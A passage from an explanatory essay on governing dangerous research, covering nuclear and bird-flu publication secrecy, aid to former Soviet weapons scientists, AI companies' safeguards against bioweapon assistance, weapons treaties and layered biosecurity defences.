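It is less clear how much this slowed Germany. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes a chain reaction in ordinary uranium possible. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Germany could not get graphite pure enough and was right to reject what it had. If so, the withheld American data would have helped little, contrary to the popular story that German physicists gave up on a cheap reactor because American silence left them relying on a mistaken experiment. German physicists also worked out some of the withheld ideas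 for themselves.

Secrecy about fission research unintentionally prompted a call for a Soviet bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a bomb project.

### Disputes over publishing biology

Biologists have faced the same choice about whether to publish several times since 2000, usually after finishing the experiment. The best-known dispute began in 2011, after two groups had altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details, then reversed itself in March 2012, and both papers appeared within three months. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed the results to watch for similar changes in nature. Opponents argued that few agencies could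 use the results and that nobody could withdraw them once they were published.

The board faced some of the problems that Szilard had failed to overcome. Many scientists already knew the results, the two groups worked in different countries, and nobody had a trusted way to give the details only to people who needed them. Such a way now exists on a small scale. When *Science* published the 2025 study of AI-designed proteins, an outside organisation held the sensitive data and released it only to applicants it had vetted, much as Szilard had proposed for fission.

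American policy has been shifting from controlling publication to controlling the research itself. The government stopped funding some experiments on dangerous viruses from 2014 to 2017. A July 2026 policy starts from the principle that some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The scientists who called for a halt to mirror life made a similar judgement about work nobody had yet done. Stopping research early avoids having to keep the results secret, but it also gives up the knowledge the research would have produced, and only governments that agree will stop.

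### Jobs for former weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research. The largest programme, the International Science and Technology Center, opened in Moscow in 1994 with money from the United States, the European Union and Japan. It supported tens of thousands of people before Russia withdrew in 2015.

The exodus of weapons scientists that these governments feared did not happen, but that does not prove the money prevented it. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber came closer to testing the effect in a survey of 602 Russian scientists, published in 2005. About 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest to begin with, and those who would consider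 moving would not necessarily move. Even so, few other controls have evidence this direct.

The programmes cost little compared with weapons and suited a time when a government had collapsed and its scientists were poor. They are less useful against a state that trains its own citizens, as most successful nuclear states did.

### AI developers' safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers with separate software, and close the accounts of people who misuse the models. Some also limit access to particular abilities. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

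The public record of these safeguards is short and comes mostly from the companies. Anthropic found and removed the weapons engineers in Yemen and Russia only after Claude had written a good deal of software for them, and it doesn't know what they used next. Novices in the laboratory trial used models without the usual filters and still did no better on the main measure, so the filters may have had little uplift to prevent for beginners in mid-2025. They may matter more for stronger models and for users who know what to ask.

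Open-weight models limit what AI safeguards can achieve. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and some developers publish them so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer then can't monitor its use, close accounts or recall the model, and users can change it. If open models reach a dangerous ability one year after closed ones, safeguards on the closed models delay access to that ability by about a year.

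One response is to leave dangerous material out of an AI model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reported that small open models trained this way had much less knowledge of biological threats, and that this knowledge was hard to add later even with considerable effort. The models lost little of their other abilities. The paper recommended using other safeguards alongside filtering. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also recommends removing such information, along with filters for specialised biological design tools.

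Many of those tools come from universities, which usually publish them. Steph Guerra, who led a study of AI and biological weapons for the research organisation RAND, told Axios that open biological tools and data worry her more than the proprietary ones that drug companies already guard. She proposes tiered access, so legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data. Tiered access would slow some research and would have to begin before the data was public.

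### How long treaties took

| Weapon | First use | Treaty | Delay (years) | What the treaty prohibits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 10 | Use |
| Chemical | 1915 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 78 | Use and possession |
| Biological | 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 10 | Use |
| Biological | 1915 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 57 | Possession |
| Nuclear | 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | Spread to further states |

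The nuclear bomb came 6.6 years after the discovery of fission, and the nuclear treaty came about 23 years after the bomb, in 1968. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty let all five keep theirs. Germany used chlorine gas at Ypres 141 years after chlorine was discovered, but only about half a year after starting serious work on gas weapons. The first treaty followed ten years after Ypres. The ban on environmental warfare also came about ten years after the first cloud seeding in Laos. Faster research would produce weapons sooner, but nothing in this record suggests that treaties would also come sooner.

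A treaty can, however, cover a weapon before it exists. The Geneva Protocol covered nerve agents 11 years before Schrader discovered them, because it prohibited poisonous gases in general. The Biological Weapons Convention likewise covers organisms that nobody has made yet. A new weapon may therefore already be illegal if it belongs to a prohibited class, but no treaty would initially cover a new kind of weapon, as the fission bomb was in 1945.

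Governments have also banned weapons before using them. The 1899 Hague agreement against gas projectiles failed within 16 years. A 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers seems to have held, perhaps because armies did not much want them.

An agreement on AI itself may be harder to reach. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with past arms control on eight points and finds conditions less favourable on most. The ratings are his own judgement, but businesses everywhere clearly want better AI, whereas a uranium plant has few civilian uses.

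### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking whether its members comply. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments chosen to keep the convention's official records, enlarged its secret biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the convention provided no inspectors to investigate, and Russia admitted the cause only in 1992.

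Inspectors might have made the Soviet biological programme smaller or riskier to hide, but they probably would not have found all of it. Although the nuclear and chemical treaties have inspectors and better records, biological work is harder to inspect, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look alike and a small laboratory is easy to miss. After the 1991 war, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than any treaty is likely to grant, yet Iraq denied having an offensive biological programme until July 1995 and admitted filling weapons only the next month, after Hussein Kamel defected.

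Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* says the convention predates today's AI and is poorly suited to the problems AI raises. The convention bans biological weapons regardless of how they are designed, but it provides no way to detect that AI has made designing them easier.

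### States, small groups and layers of defence

Most of these controls affect states and small groups differently.

| Control | Effect on a state | Effect on a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Warn other governments, unless the state stays out or leaves | Help keep bomb material out of reach |
| Arms treaties | Bind members, with inspections for some weapons | Work only through national criminal law |
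| Export controls | Usually delay | Can block |
| DNA-order screening | Little, since a state can make its own DNA | Can block or expose |
| AI safeguards | Little, if the state has its own models | Can withhold help, unless an open model provides it |

According to CNAS (2024), states are unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Small groups have tried more often but have usually failed because the work is difficult. AI is more likely to make the work easier than to make the weapons more manageable or precise. If the work becomes easier, stopping small groups would depend more on controls on materials, while fear of retaliation or exposure would still restrain states.

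Guerra's August 2026 study for RAND develops this distinction into a plan. It considers only attacks at least ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). It sorts possible attackers into six types, from a poorly equipped individual to a state whose science rivals America's. Ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt, and states are the reverse. The study therefore proposes nine defences to restrict information and materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. It counts public health preparedness as deterrence because an attack that would achieve little is less attractive. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the ability to trace an attack to its source as a deterrent.

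Several defences together can stop many more attempts than one if they fail independently. If each of three defences stops 60 percent of attempts, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent, get past all three. But if each defence stops the same 60 percent, because it stops every unskilled attacker and no skilled one, the other 40 percent get past all three, and the second and third defences add nothing. Layered defences help most when they rely on different weaknesses in attackers, as screening DNA orders and safeguards on AI models do.

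These controls also help if the people who run them share what they see. An AI company, a DNA supplier and a government agency might each notice signs too slight to act on, but the RAND study argues that together those signs could reveal a pattern. Companies would have to pass on information about customers who are nearly all innocent, so privacy rules would matter as much as the software.

Several of the nine defences would be weaker if the United States adopted them alone. The hardest to build would take more than four years, so governments would have to start before they knew how much AI had added to the danger.
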